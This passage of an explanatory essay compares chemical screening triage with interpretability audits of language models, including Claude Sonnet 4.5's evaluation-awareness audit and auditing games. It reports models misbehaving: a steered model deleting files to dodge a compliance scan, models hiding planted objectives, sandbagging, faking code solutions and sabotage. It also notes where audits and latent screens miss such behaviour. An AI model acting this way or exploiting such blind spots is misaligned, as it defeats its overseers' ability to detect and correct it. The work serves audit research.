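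The baseline k / N assumes that every latent is equally likely to reach the top by luck, but latents whose activation varies a lot are more likely to. The auditor can correct for this by shuffling the texts between the two sides of each comparison and counting again how often each latent reaches the top. Latents that still rank high after shuffling are noisy, while those that rank high only with the unshuffled texts respond to something that many comparisons share, such as length or formality.

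The choice of comparisons matters even more. If all 40 compare the same early snapshot with the same final model, and the final model has become more deceptive everywhere, a good deception latent would become a frequent hitter. It would resemble the true binder that hit four of Baell and Holloway's six screens. Some comparisons should therefore use text in which nobody could be lying, such as two sets of multiplication tables in different layouts.

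Such pairs could also serve as the nuisance plate. The auditor would prepare sets of honest text that differ in only one respect, such as length, bullet points or the chat format, and run the whole screen on them, including the labels. If "deception" ranks near the top for bullet points, she knows her screen is sensitive to them before she uses it on a model. A chemist may wait years for a compound to build up a record, but the auditor can give every latent in a new dictionary a record of 40 comparisons before the audit starts.

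But the record applies only to that dictionary. Latent 731,204 in the next one will be unrelated, and in Paulo and Belrose's experiment, most latents in a large dictionary had no counterpart once the seed changed. A register therefore has to store something that stays useful when the dictionary changes. It can store directions or the tests in the table, which work on any dictionary. For dense latents, it makes sense to store the whole subspace they span, since that seems to survive a change of seed. If P is the projection onto that subspace and d is a new latent's unit direction, then ‖Pd‖² is the share of d that lies inside it. With 30 independent stored directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction would score about 0.013, so a score of 0.8 would be a clear match.

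Stored directions apply only to the same layer of the same model, and further training can shift them. For a new model, the auditor has to run every latent through the tests again. She can't tell from a latent's position in a dictionary that it will respond to brackets, whereas a chemist can spot a suspect fragment in a molecule's formula before buying the molecule.

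## Triage in a frontier model audit

Triage orders filters, counter-screens and orthogonal assays so that only the few hits most likely to be true reach the most resource-intensive tests. In a chemical screen against the enzyme KAT6A, triage narrowed 243,000 compounds to one.

### From 243,000 compounds to one

The enzyme KAT6A attaches small chemical tags called acetyl groups to histones, the proteins that DNA winds around. The tags loosen the packing of the DNA and help keep certain genes active, including some that keep cells dividing. Chemists in Australia wanted to block the enzyme so that cancer cells would stop dividing. *An efficient high-throughput screening method for MYST family acetyltransferases* (Falk, Connor and colleagues, 2011) describes the screening method, and *Action Plan for Hit Identification (APHID)* (2020) uses the screen as a worked example of triage.

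The readout was AlphaScreen, the paired-bead method used to derive the PAINS alerts. KAT6A tags a fragment of histone, and an antibody that attaches to the tag brings the beads together. A compound that blocks KAT6A leaves the fragment untagged, so the well dims. The well also dims if the compound absorbs the light or keeps the antibody off the tag. Most of the hits interfered with the readout in ways like these.

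| Stage | Purpose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Primary screen | Find compounds that dim the well | 243,000 compounds tested |
| Interference filter | Drop compounds with a PAINS alert | 460 removed |
| Counter-screens | Drop compounds that disturb the beads, the light or the antibody | Many removed |
| Orthogonal assay | Measure the enzyme's activity by radioactivity instead of light | 1 left |
| Binding test | Check that the compound attaches to KAT6A and comes off again | Passed |
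| Fresh synthesis | Check that the activity does not come from an impurity | Passed |
| Screening and literature history | Check whether similar compounds are frequent hitters | Passed |
| Tests of similar compounds | Check that activity depends on the exact structure | Passed |

The standard AlphaScreen counter-screen missed a large group of compounds that resembled the acetyl tag and so bound to the antibody. The chemists therefore built a second counter-screen that left out KAT6A and used histone fragments already carrying the tag. Any compound that still dimmed the well had to be an artifact, because there was no enzyme to block.

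The remaining compound, CTX-0124143, then went through tests that made its activity more believable. The chemists had screened it and nine similar compounds against other targets, using four technologies in nine screens altogether. Only CTX-0124143 and one close relative had ever been active, and only against KAT6A. The relative has a chlorine atom in place of a fluorine but is otherwise identical, yet it needed a concentration more than a hundred times higher to halve the enzyme's activity. Such sensitivity to structure is expected of a molecule that fits a pocket in the enzyme. The chemists later developed compounds that work at a few nanomolar and treat lymphoma in mice.

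The table lists the stages in the recommended order. In the real project, resynthesis also eliminated many compounds, so the chemists must have run some stages earlier than the table shows. They write that they would have found CTX-0124143 sooner if they had built the right counter-screen or binding test at the start.

Out of curiosity, they also tested 52 of the 460 compounds that the filter had removed, choosing those with the cleanest records in past screens. Twenty-one were inactive, 20 failed the counter-screen and 11 looked like selective inhibitors. The chemists did not pursue the 11, arguing that a compound that reacts chemically with the enzyme can pass every test in the table and still be impossible to improve into a drug. Such a compound does block KAT6A, but it would be a false hit in a search for useful starting points.

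Another screen shows how many false hits can survive when successive tests share a readout. *A Cell-Free Fluorometric High-Throughput Screen for Inhibitors of Rtt109-Catalyzed Histone Acetylation* tested 225,703 compounds against a yeast enzyme that also acetylates histones, and found 1,587 hits. Its readout was a probe that glows when it reacts with coenzyme A, a by-product of the enzyme's work. Structural filters removed about half of the hits. The researchers then ran a counter-screen without the enzyme, measured dose-response curves and retested fresh samples. From the compounds that remained, they chose 54 for an orthogonal assay that uses antibodies to detect the acetylated histones directly. Of these, 48 (89%) failed, and a radioactive assay confirmed three of the six that passed.

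### Which test to run first

*The essential roles of chemistry in high-throughput screening triage* gives limited resources as the basic reason for triage. A laboratory with unlimited resources could take every hit through increasingly expensive follow-up tests, but the order of the tests matters when the budget is limited.

Suppose test A costs a per hit and removes a share p of the hits that reach it, while test B costs b and removes a share q. Running A first costs a + (1 − p)b per hit, because only the survivors go on to B. Running B first costs b + (1 − q)a. Comparing the two shows that A should come first if

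a / p < b / q

The rule is to run tests in order of their cost per hit removed. At this stage nearly all hits are false, so p and q are close to the shares of false hits that the tests remove. The figures in this example are invented:

| Test of a latent | Cost per hit | Share of hits removed | Cost per hit removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert its strongest tokens into ordinary text | $1 | 50% | $2 |
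| Steer the model on 100 scenarios | $20 | 80% | $25 |
| Score its label with a second language model | $10 | 10% | $100 |

For 1,000 hits, running the tests in the table's order costs $12,000. Running them strictly from cheapest to most expensive would cost $15,000, because the second labelling model would check 500 latents and remove only 50 of them before steering began.

The shares must be measured on the hits that reach each test, because two tests may remove the same hits. The rule also doesn't account for true hits, so a test that wrongly discards many of them can look better than it is.

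Some tests take about the same amount of work however many hits there are. Training a second dictionary with a new seed, for example, takes about the same compute whether the auditor has ten latents to look up in it or a thousand. If she is going to train it anyway, she should do so first, since it shortens the list for every later test. The same applies to precautions built into the screen. The Rtt109 researchers ran the first part of their library without detergent, and 0.62% of those compounds inhibited the enzyme by more than half. They added a little detergent for the rest, and 0.18% of those compounds did. The two parts contained different compounds, so the detergent may not explain the whole drop, but it costs very little per well and can prevent false hits that would otherwise each need a test.

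### The ranking for Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes a white-box audit, which examines a model's internals as well as its behaviour. Anthropic believed it was the first such audit of a frontier language model before release. The staff's work can be read as a triage, although they did not set out to follow a chemical protocol.

The library was a dictionary for the model's middle layer, with latents numbered past one million. Anthropic scored each latent on eight datasets by how much its average activation rose from an early snapshot to the final model. Four of the datasets tempt the model to misbehave: machine-written "honeypot" scenarios, and sets about blackmail, research sabotage and financial crimes. Two others prompt the model for its opinions and test for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The last two, random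 training documents and ordinary chat questions, serve mainly as controls.

The table shows the ten latents that rose most on three of the datasets. An asterisk marks a label that a person wrote to replace the automatic one.

| Rank | Honeypots | Research sabotage | Blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fake or suspicious content* | Fake or suspicious content* | Machine-generated text* |
| 2 | AI refusal and cautious response language | Structured document formatting | Rationalism and AI safety* |
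| 3 | Word fragments and partial tokens | Quantitative data in business documents | Structured formal text and conversation formatting |
| 4 | Structured document formatting | Colons after JSON field names | Sexual roleplay* |
| 5 | Harmful "how to" requests | Word fragments and partial tokens | Fake or suspicious content* |
| 6 | Colons after JSON field names | C# code structure and syntax | Business email |
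| 7 | End of polite requests | Document structure and formatting markers | Fictional content and entities* |
| 8 | Prompt injection attempts | Machine-generated text* | Enthusiasm in positive writing |
| 9 | Machine-generated text* | Sexual roleplay* | Personal storytelling |
| 10 | JavaScript and related code syntax | Measurements in parentheses | Personal narratives with constraints |

(JSON is a format for structured data, and prompt injection hides instructions to a model inside the text it processes.)

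These lists and the one for financial crimes have 40 places in total, filled by 26 different labels. Anthropic selected four labels for closer study: "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". The last is active on text from communities that discuss the dangers of AI. All four could plausibly help a model recognise an artificial test.

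The labels must have guided this choice, because the ranks alone would not have produced it. "Colons after JSON field names" appears on three of the four lists, as often as "machine-generated text" and more often than "fictional content and entities". "Sexual roleplay" is also on three lists and, oddly, comes first on the one for financial crimes. Perhaps the latent responds to roleplay in general, and a scenario about a fictional company counts as roleplay. That would make it relevant to test recognition too, but Anthropic did not include it among the directions it went on to test. The people who rewrote labels by hand chose latents that already interested them, so the remaining labels had less scrutiny.

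The two control sets serve as blanks for the ranking. Activations hardly changed on the training documents. They changed a great deal on the chat questions, but nine of the top ten labels there concern the markers between turns or the way users begin their messages. Training had therefore changed how the model processes the chat format regardless of subject, which is a reason to discount formatting latents on the other lists. None of the four selected latents is among the top ten for chat.

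The final model often writes that a scenario looks like a test, which could by itself raise the activation of a latent for fakery. On the honeypots, Anthropic therefore recorded activations only on the prompts, before the model had written anything. The "fake or suspicious content" latent still ranked first. However, these honeypots closely resemble scenarios used in the model's training, so the rise could reflect familiarity with that kind of scenario rather than recognition of tests in general.

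None of the latents that rose most related to deception or secrecy. Anthropic considers this mildly reassuring but says the experiments are "far from airtight". That caution is sensible, because latents labeled with these topics stayed inactive during most of the lies in DeLeeuw and colleagues' game.

### Amplifying the difference between two models

One of the audit's methods needs no dictionary and no labels. Before a language model picks its next token, it gives every possible token a score called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Logit diff amplification generates text from the scores

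amplified = final + α (final − earlier)

If α is 0, this is the final model, and if α is −1, it is the earlier one. If α is 1, it is the earlier model plus twice the difference between the two. Suppose only two words are possible, "test" and "task", and the logit of "test" is 2 below that of "task" in the earlier model and equal to it in the final one. The probability of "test" is then 12% in the earlier model, 50% in the final model and 88% in the amplified one.

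Anthropic applied this to the honeypots and found that amplification made the model write more often, and earlier in its answer, that it was in a test. In one scenario, the amplified version's answer mentioned a test, while the final model's did not.

This is an orthogonal assay for the claim that training strengthened the model's tendency to treat such scenarios as tests. It is an undemanding one, because the final model already mentioned tests more often than the earlier snapshot, and amplifying a difference should enlarge it. It also uses the same honeypots, so it cannot rule out effects specific to those scenarios. But it makes it unlikely that the whole finding is an artifact of the dictionary.

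The UK AI Security Institute asked the model directly whether it was looking at an evaluation, and found that it was not especially good at telling compared with earlier models. Anthropic therefore suggests that the model had this ability early on, and that training mainly made it attend more to the ability.

### Pushing the model away from fourteen directions

To find out whether the model uses these representations, Anthropic steered it away from 14 directions at every token. Four were the selected latents, and six were other latents that the staff had found by less systematic searches, with labels such as "living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of contrasting prompts. For example, the staff subtracted the model's activation after a sentence announcing a real scenario from its activation after one announcing a fictional scenario. Because these four directions don't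 depend on the dictionary or its labels, they provide a partly independent test of the same idea.

Without steering, the model mentioned being tested in more than 80 of the 100 honeypots and never took the misaligned action. All 14 steering interventions significantly reduced these mentions. Some also led to misaligned actions, mostly on 1% to 5% of the prompts and never on more than 8% or 9%. Steering with ten random latents, scaled to the same length as the chosen ones, led to no misaligned actions but somewhat reduced the mentions. Part of the reduction therefore comes from steering itself, regardless of the latent used.

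Eight misaligned actions in 100 are hard to attribute to chance. If steering made no difference and eight such actions fell at random among 100 steered and 100 unsteered answers, all eight would be in the steered answers about 0.3% of the time. With 14 directions tested, the chance that at least one would produce such a result is about 5%. For a result of 5 in 100, that chance is about a third, so the smaller effects are weak evidence individually. The random latents strengthen the evidence that steering has an effect, because they add many more answers with no misaligned actions. But they are weaker evidence that a particular latent differs from other latents, because there are only ten of them, and an ordinary latent would beat all ten with a probability of 1 in 11.

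The comparison also slightly favours the chosen latents. Anthropic set the steering strengths for these latents by trial, looking for the largest visible effects that left the answers coherent, and excluded garbled transcripts. It then used the same strengths for the random latents. The directions from contrasting prompts differed in length from the latent directions, so the random latents are not a matched control for them.

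The most striking transcript came from steering along one of those directions. The model plays a company assistant that has been giving trade secrets to students. A compliance scan is about to expose this, but a maintenance window would let it delete the files without a trace. Without steering, the model refuses to delete anything and doesn't mention a test. When Anthropic's staff steered it away from "testing" and towards "conversation", it did its routine tasks and then deleted the files. This would fit the unsteered model having silently recognised the test. But the steered model didn't discuss its decision, which is unusual for misaligned answers to such scenarios, and Anthropic acknowledges that the steering may simply have damaged its reasoning.

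The effect was smaller or absent elsewhere:

| Test set | Answers that mention a test, no push | Misaligned, no push | Misaligned, with a push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | At most 8–9% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | A few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4, the previous model, misbehaved on about 11% of the honeypots and more than 40% of the research sabotage prompts. A few percent is a small part of the gap between the two models on research sabotage. On the honeypots, the worst push closed most of the gap, but that figure is the highest of 14. Anthropic concludes that awareness of being tested explains some but not all of the improvement over earlier models on certain evaluations.

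Steering had a stronger effect on an earlier snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 than on the final model. Nearly every steering intervention eliminated the snapshot's remarks about being tested, and some raised its rate of misaligned actions above that of Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic takes this as evidence that later training also improved the model in ways unrelated to test awareness. But the same pattern would appear if the final model had more redundant ways of recognising tests.

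The staff repeated the steering in longer conversations, using 50 scenarios in which a second model plays the people and systems around the model under test. They had to steer less strongly because the model broke down sooner. Two directions, "fake or suspicious content" and the fictional-against-real pair, increased several kinds of worrying behaviour, and the strongest effects were well outside the range produced by random latents. The steered model mostly followed bad instructions rather than pursuing its own aims. In one case it trained a system on user data marked "do not use" while stating that this broke the rules.

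### Suspecting a test or suspecting fraud

The audit's main conclusion holds only if the "fake or suspicious content" latent is part of how the model recognises a test. The latent is active on false statements and made-up terms, and makes the words "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious" more likely. But a latent that helps the model notice fraud would also be active on the honeypots, which are full of hidden payments, falsified records and incriminating files. If the staff suppressed it, the model might misbehave because it failed to recognise that an action was wrong, even if its belief about whether the scenario was real didn't change.

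Anthropic considers a similar possibility, that a direction may combine awareness of testing with ethical behaviour. It says it "cannot definitively rule out" this explanation but thinks it less likely because neither the contrasting prompts nor the examples for the latents refer directly to ethics. That argument is stronger for the prompts, since the fictional-against-real pair contains no hint of fraud and yielded one of the two most effective directions in the longer conversations. It is weaker for the latent, because words like "fraud" and "suspicious" are closely related to ethics.

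A counter-screen could separate latents for recognising tests from latents for fraud. The auditor would write realistic and obviously artificial scenarios, some of each with fraud and some without. A latent for recognising tests should be active on the artificial scenarios even if everyone in them is honest. A latent for fraud should be active on a realistic account of embezzlement. Ordinary documents and chat questions can't separate the two because most contain neither fraud nor an artificial setting.

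### Behaviour without any push

Steering can affect a model through a representation that matters little in normal operation, so Anthropic also checked whether the four latents predict unsteered behaviour. The team used the earlier snapshot because the final model mentioned testing so often that too few answers lacked such a remark. They sampled ten answers to each of the 100 honeypots and sorted the 1,000 answers into three groups: aligned with a remark about testing, aligned without one, and misaligned without one. Misaligned answers with such a remark were too rare to form a fourth group.

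Activations over the whole transcript were moderately good at showing which answers mentioned a test, unsurprisingly, since the transcript includes the remark. Among answers that did not mention a test, the latents distinguished aligned from misaligned ones weakly but better than chance. The results were weaker still when the staff used activations on the prompt alone.

The prompt-only analysis can't explain why the model behaved well in some answers to a honeypot and badly in others, because all ten answers follow the same prompt and the latents therefore have the same values. It can only show which scenarios tend to bring out misbehaviour. In effect, it compares 100 scenarios rather than 1,000 answers, and the scenarios differ in many ways besides how artificial they look.

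Anthropic nevertheless infers that, because "fake or suspicious content" became more active during training and suppressing it increases misaligned actions, the rise is "likely partially responsible" for the model's better behaviour on these tests. This is plausible, but the suppression was strong enough to change behaviour visibly, and the rise during training may have been far smaller. The gradient method that Guo and colleagues tested could roughly estimate the effect of a change the size of that rise. The weak predictions suggest that such a change has little effect from one scenario to the next.

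### Tests that the audit lacked

The audit had blank controls for the ranking, counter-screens for the model's own remarks and for damage from steering, and one orthogonal assay. The staff also checked that the dictionary fitted both snapshots. Anthropic gives no rate of false hits for the ranking, and does not report these further tests:

| Test | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Repeat the ranking between two random halves of one snapshot's data | How many latents rise that far by chance |
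| Look for the four latents in a dictionary trained with a new seed | Whether they depend on one training run |
| Use the handwritten labels to predict activations on new passages | Whether the labels fit more than the strongest examples |
| Vary fraud and artificiality separately | Which of the two the latents respond to |
| Steer away from latents that rose but were not selected | Whether the four differ from the rest of the list |
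| Push towards the latents as well as away | Whether remarks about testing then increase |

Steering away from the unselected latents would probably be the most useful follow-up. The ten random latents control for an arbitrary push, but "colons after JSON field names" is a closer control because it went through the same selection as "fake or suspicious content" and rose on many of the same scenarios. If suppressing it also led the model to delete files, the labels would be much weaker evidence. Running all 26 labels on the 100 honeypots would take 2,600 answers. The staff had already generated about 2,400 for the 14 directions and the ten controls, if each random latent ran on every prompt.

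In the KAT6A project, too, the chemists rejected some compounds on sight, but every compound that passed the filter went through the counter-screens. In the audit, 22 of the 26 labels were dropped without any reported test of their effects. A true hit with an uninteresting label would have been dropped with them, and nobody can estimate how many of the 22 were false.

### Screening transcripts

An auditor can also use a screen to choose transcripts instead of latents. Anthropic did this with text alone when it searched 250,000 conversations from early testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for signs of distress. The search flagged 1,195 of them, or 0.48%. If it wrongly flagged one ordinary conversation in 1,000, about 250 of the 1,195 would be false hits, and at four in 1,000, about 1,000 would be.

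By April 2026, for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic was using latents to pick out training transcripts, with a threshold at the 99th percentile of a calibration set. Such a threshold largely fixes the number of hits in advance. Suppose the calibration set consists of ordinary transcripts, and the auditor takes one peak activation from each. Every latent will then flag about 1% of ordinary transcripts, whether or not anything is wrong with them. With 20 latents that vary independently, at least one will flag

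1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

of ordinary transcripts. A million transcripts would yield more than 180,000 hits, far too many to read. That is why the step that removes transcripts where the concept merely appears in the text matters so much, and why its own error rate would be worth measuring.

Confirming a hit is easier here than in the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a "reward hacking" latent flags a transcript, a reader can often see whether the model tampered with its tests, without trusting the dictionary or the label. A latent with a slightly wrong label can still be useful if it points to the right transcripts. The method is harder to check when the model's text looks innocent and the activations are the only evidence. Anthropic's researchers had a blank control for unspoken awareness of testing in Claude Opus 4.6, in which natural language explanations flagged 4% of ordinary coding transcripts.

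## Missed hits and the strictness of triage

The KAT6A chemists needed only one good compound, so they could lose others and still succeed. If a library contains 20 true hits and triage wrongly discards each with a probability of 90%, at least one still survives 88% of the time. An auditor who has to find every dangerous property of a model needs triage that discards far fewer true hits. If there are 20 such properties and her triage keeps each with a probability of 90%, she finds all 20 only 12% of the time.

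A researcher doesn't need to keep every latent that responds to a property. A large dictionary can split one property among several latents, and any of them can lead her to it. If three latents respond to the same property and each has a 73% chance of surviving triage, at least one survives 98% of the time, provided they fail independently. Similar latents probably fail the same tests, so the real figure is between 73% and 98%.

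### When a hit is worth a test

A hit is worth following up if

p × L > c

where p is the probability that the hit is true, L is the loss averted by confirming a true hit, and c is the cost of the test. In the invented screen of a million latents, the predictive value after one pass was 0.18%. Follow-up then pays only if L is more than 1 / 0.0018, or about 556, times c. A $20 test is worth running if a confirmed hit would avert a loss of more than about $11,000. For a model that might sabotage its developer's work, the auditor would gladly spend $200,000 to test all 10,018 hits. For one that flatters its users a little too much, she might not.

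L is usually smaller than the full harm. If the developer would find the problem another way half the time, confirming the hit averts only half the harm. Confirming a second latent for an already confirmed property averts almost none.

The simple rule also leaves out the cost K of acting on a false hit, such as delaying a release or retraining a model to remove something harmless. If the test passes true hits with probability s and false hits with probability α, and she acts on every hit that passes, the rule becomes

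p s L − (1 − p) α K > c

With p at 0.18%, s at 90% and α at 1%, the left side is positive only if L is more than about six times K. So if a false accusation does more than about a sixth as much harm as a missed danger, she should test further before acting, even when the tests are free.

### What each test loses

Each further test loses some true hits. If independent tests each keep 90% of them, three tests keep 73%, five keep 59%, and ten keep 35%. Some features may also be missing from the dictionary before the first test, since SAEs recovered only 7% to 43% of the known features in one synthetic dataset. At 43% recovery, three such tests would leave 31% of the known features.

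In the version of the example without artifacts, 16.2 true and 100 false hits remain after the auditor runs two tests. She could send all of them to a conclusive examination that costs c per hit. Running a third test first would remove 99 false hits and 1.6 true ones, saving about 101 examinations. Even if the third test is free, it is worth running only when 101c is more than 1.6L, that is, when L is below about 62c. When the danger is graver, she should stop filtering sooner and examine more hits.

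She can also relax the rule for combining tests. Instead of dropping a latent at its first failure, she could run all three tests on every latent and keep those that pass at least two:

| Rule | True hits kept, of 20 | False hits kept, of about a million | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass all three tests | 14.6 | 1 | 94% |
| Pass at least two | 19.4 | 298 | 6% |

The looser rule recovers almost five true hits but requires about 60 extra examinations for each. The rule only works if automating the tests is practical, because nearly every latent has to go through at least two of them.

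A researcher who checks a sample of the rejected latents learns little about how many true hits she has lost. If she examines 300 and finds no true hit, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the rejected latents are true hits. But if she rejected a million latents, nearly 10,000 true hits could still be among them. She would learn more by putting known true hits through the triage and counting how many pass.

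### Positive controls

Chemists do this on every plate. Rockefeller University advises investigating a plate whose controls fail the quality criteria, rather than keeping its data because the compounds have already been tested. The usual criterion is the Z′ score, which compares the scatter of the two controls with the distance between their means. If uninhibited wells average 10,000 units of light with a standard deviation of 500, and fully inhibited wells average 1,000 with a standard deviation of 200, then

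Z′ = 1 − 3 × (500 + 200) / (10,000 − 1,000) = 0.77

This is comfortably above the usual standard of 0.5.

An auditor could calculate the same score for latent 731,204. Suppose she runs 30 batches of scenarios on two models, one that she knows to be honest in them and one trained to lie in them. The latent's average activation is 0.02 in the honest model, with a standard deviation of 0.01 between batches, and 0.11 in the lying one, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Z′ is then 1 − 3 × 0.03 / 0.09, or 0, so the three-standard-deviation bands around the two means just touch. If the scatter comes only from the choice of scenarios, batches four times as large would halve both standard deviations and raise Z′ to 0.5.

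A good Z′ does not rule out artifacts, because the latent may be responding to a difference in style between the two models. Z′ also depends on the strength of the control. A model that lies in every scenario is easy to separate from an honest one, but the auditor may be looking for a model that lies in one scenario out of a hundred.

For a claim that a latent tracks deception, the positive control can be a set of texts known to involve deception. For a claim about a model's disposition, the control has to be a model known to have that disposition. Researchers train such models, called model organisms, on purpose and often use them in auditing games, in which auditors have to work out what is wrong with a model without knowing how it was trained.

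### A model trained to please its graders

The best-known model organism comes from a 2025 study by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who used a version of it, the model started as Claude 3.5 Haiku and was trained on invented documents about an Oxford study of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The fictional study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as favoring chocolate in recipes and penalizing advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that investigated the model found this hidden objective.

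Trenton Bricken and colleagues then gave the task to language-model agents that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that a single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and that agents often failed because they fixed on an early hypothesis. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Just four independent attempts at 13% would have about a 42% chance of at least one success, so either the agents' failures tended to be correlated or the pooling step overlooked some correct answers. These rates may be somewhat high, because the researchers used the same game to develop the agents.

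Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the data used to make the model, but failed with one whose training text left out the invented documents. An SAE learns a dictionary entry for a concept only if the entry helps reconstruct many activations. The concept "known biases of reward models" is common in the invented documents but rare in ordinary text, so an SAE trained on ordinary text is unlikely to learn it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that the successful SAE may have worked mainly as a complicated way to search the incriminating documents. It is therefore a poor positive control for an audit in which nobody knows which documents are incriminating.

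In 2026 they therefore repeated the game with an SAE and a natural language autoencoder, which writes out activations as text, and trained both only on generic data. Agents with the autoencoder could find the root cause without access to the model's training data. The SAE did not reliably help in any condition. It had latents for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. The autoencoder had an advantage because it started as a copy of the model being investigated, so it already contained what that model had learned from the invented documents.

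The results also depended on the layer. Both tools read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a latent for reward-model bias. Results from autoencoders trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model often included references to particular biases but never to reward models, possibly because later layers hold what the model is about to write, such as a recipe with chocolate, rather than why. In a real audit nobody would know the right layer in advance, so an auditor who reads only one could miss the objective completely.

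Some features of the experiment favoured the autoencoder. The researchers changed the grading rules to credit evidence from the model's internals, which earlier rules had undervalued. The agents also knew that the model was misaligned, because their task was to find the root cause. The autoencoder did not help when agents could search the pretraining documents alone, where a query for "reward model" turned up the Oxford study almost at once.

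### Success rates by tool

A tool that finds one planted objective may not find others. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 behaviours, including flattery, secret loyalty to Russia's interests and faking solutions to programming problems. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers also trained every model not to confess, using one of two methods.

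An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each tool, and could always chat with the model as well.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Fixing the start of the reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
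| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper model writes many varied inputs and returns all the results, so the agent doesn't have to think of the inputs itself. Steering towards honesty did harm because steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time on these false leads.

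SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model, although they helped in some cases. On one model sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. Two of the helper techniques reached 15 of 16 on the same model.

In another case, the auditing agents missed a hit that the screen had already found. The model faked its solutions to programming problems, and the SAE returned a latent labelled with input and output formats for competitive programming. The latent was directly relevant, but the agents asked general questions about coding and never tested for faked solutions. An auditor could easily pass over "colons after JSON field names" for the same reason.

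*Introspection Adapters* (2026), which trains models to report behaviours they have learned, has since outperformed all the other tools on this benchmark. But reading activations does not always help. In a different test, Anthropic asked agents to predict whether changing a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. Agents with an SAE, a natural language autoencoder or a similar tool did no better than one that saw only the transcript.

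AuditBench can't measure false accusations, because every model in it has a planted behaviour. The agent also submits ten predictions per run, and one match counts as a success, so a successful run may contain nine wrong answers. Some matches could be lucky, since an agent that always listed "flatters the user" among its ten guesses would succeed on all four flattery models without learning anything about them. Running the same agent on the original Llama and counting how often its guesses match each of the 14 behaviours would provide the missing blank control.

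### Games with innocent models

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models. Two were sandbagging, meaning that they hid their abilities during tests, and three were benign but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had 160 hours of working time to tell them apart.

The auditors flagged all three benign models and one of the two sandbaggers. Only 25% of the flagged models were sandbagging, whereas flagging models at random would have averaged 40%. In a second phase, when the auditors could retrain the models, they classified two of the five correctly. Five models are too few for either figure to be a reliable error rate. But the benign models often looked suspicious because of their odd behavior, which also triggered deception probes.

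Taylor and colleagues tried SAEs after the game and remained divided about whether the SAEs would have helped. Latents with labels about errors and hedging were prominent in the sandbagging models. But in the original Llama, which was not sandbagging, the most active latent during the tests had the label "The assistant explaining why it cannot fulfil an unethical request", even though the model had not refused anything. An auditor could easily have taken this as a sign of sandbagging.

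*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which the auditor did better. Three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work, and two were benign. A human auditor, working for up to two hours with the results of an automated tester, classified all five correctly, which guessing would do one time in 32. The saboteurs had no training in evading audits, so the task was much easier than finding the sandbaggers.

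The automated tester identified only one of the three saboteurs on its own. It had recognised sabotage in individual transcripts from the other two, but lost this evidence when it summarised about 2,100 transcripts per model. If 20 of those transcripts score 10 for misbehaviour and the rest score 2, the average is 2.08, barely higher than for a model with no such transcripts. The human auditor found the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Ranking latents by average activation can hide rare behaviour in the same way.

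With enough innocent models, researchers can measure how many more hits a stricter threshold misses. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) tested an agent that looks for harmful fine-tuning. With all its tools, the agent caught 56.2% of the attacks when it was allowed to flag 1% of the innocent models, and 6.2% when it was allowed to flag none. The stricter setting therefore missed nearly all of the attacks, but if one fine-tuned model in 1,000 were harmful, only about 5% of the models flagged at the looser setting would be harmful.

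Control models are most useful when they closely match the misaligned models. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) paired each of five misaligned models with a control trained on the same user prompts but with well-behaved answers. If a tool flags both models in a pair, it is probably responding to the prompts or to the fine-tuning itself.

### "Deception" latents that stay silent

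Whole-model games combine every source of missed hits, but misses from searching by label deserve separate attention because so many audits search this way. The latents labelled "deception" were inactive during most of the lies in DeLeeuw and colleagues' game and also on selected examples of insider trading, so their inactivity was not limited to one setting.

The relevant information may still be in the dictionary. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared deception detectors that used a Gemma model's latents with ones that used its raw activations at the same layer. Together, the latents preserved the deception signals but didn't clearly improve detection.

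*When are concealment features learned*, a forum post, suggests where such signals might be. Its author compared 3,573 pairs of answers from an open copy of the model with the hidden objective. In each pair, one answer concealed the objective and the other confessed it. After correction for multiple tests, 43 latents were consistently more active in the concealing answers. The author describes one as appreciative deflection and another as boilerplate self-description, so a search for the word "deception" would have missed both. They could still be false hits for concealment, since an honest model also gives polite, evasive answers. A counter-screen would check whether they are just as active when the model has nothing to hide.

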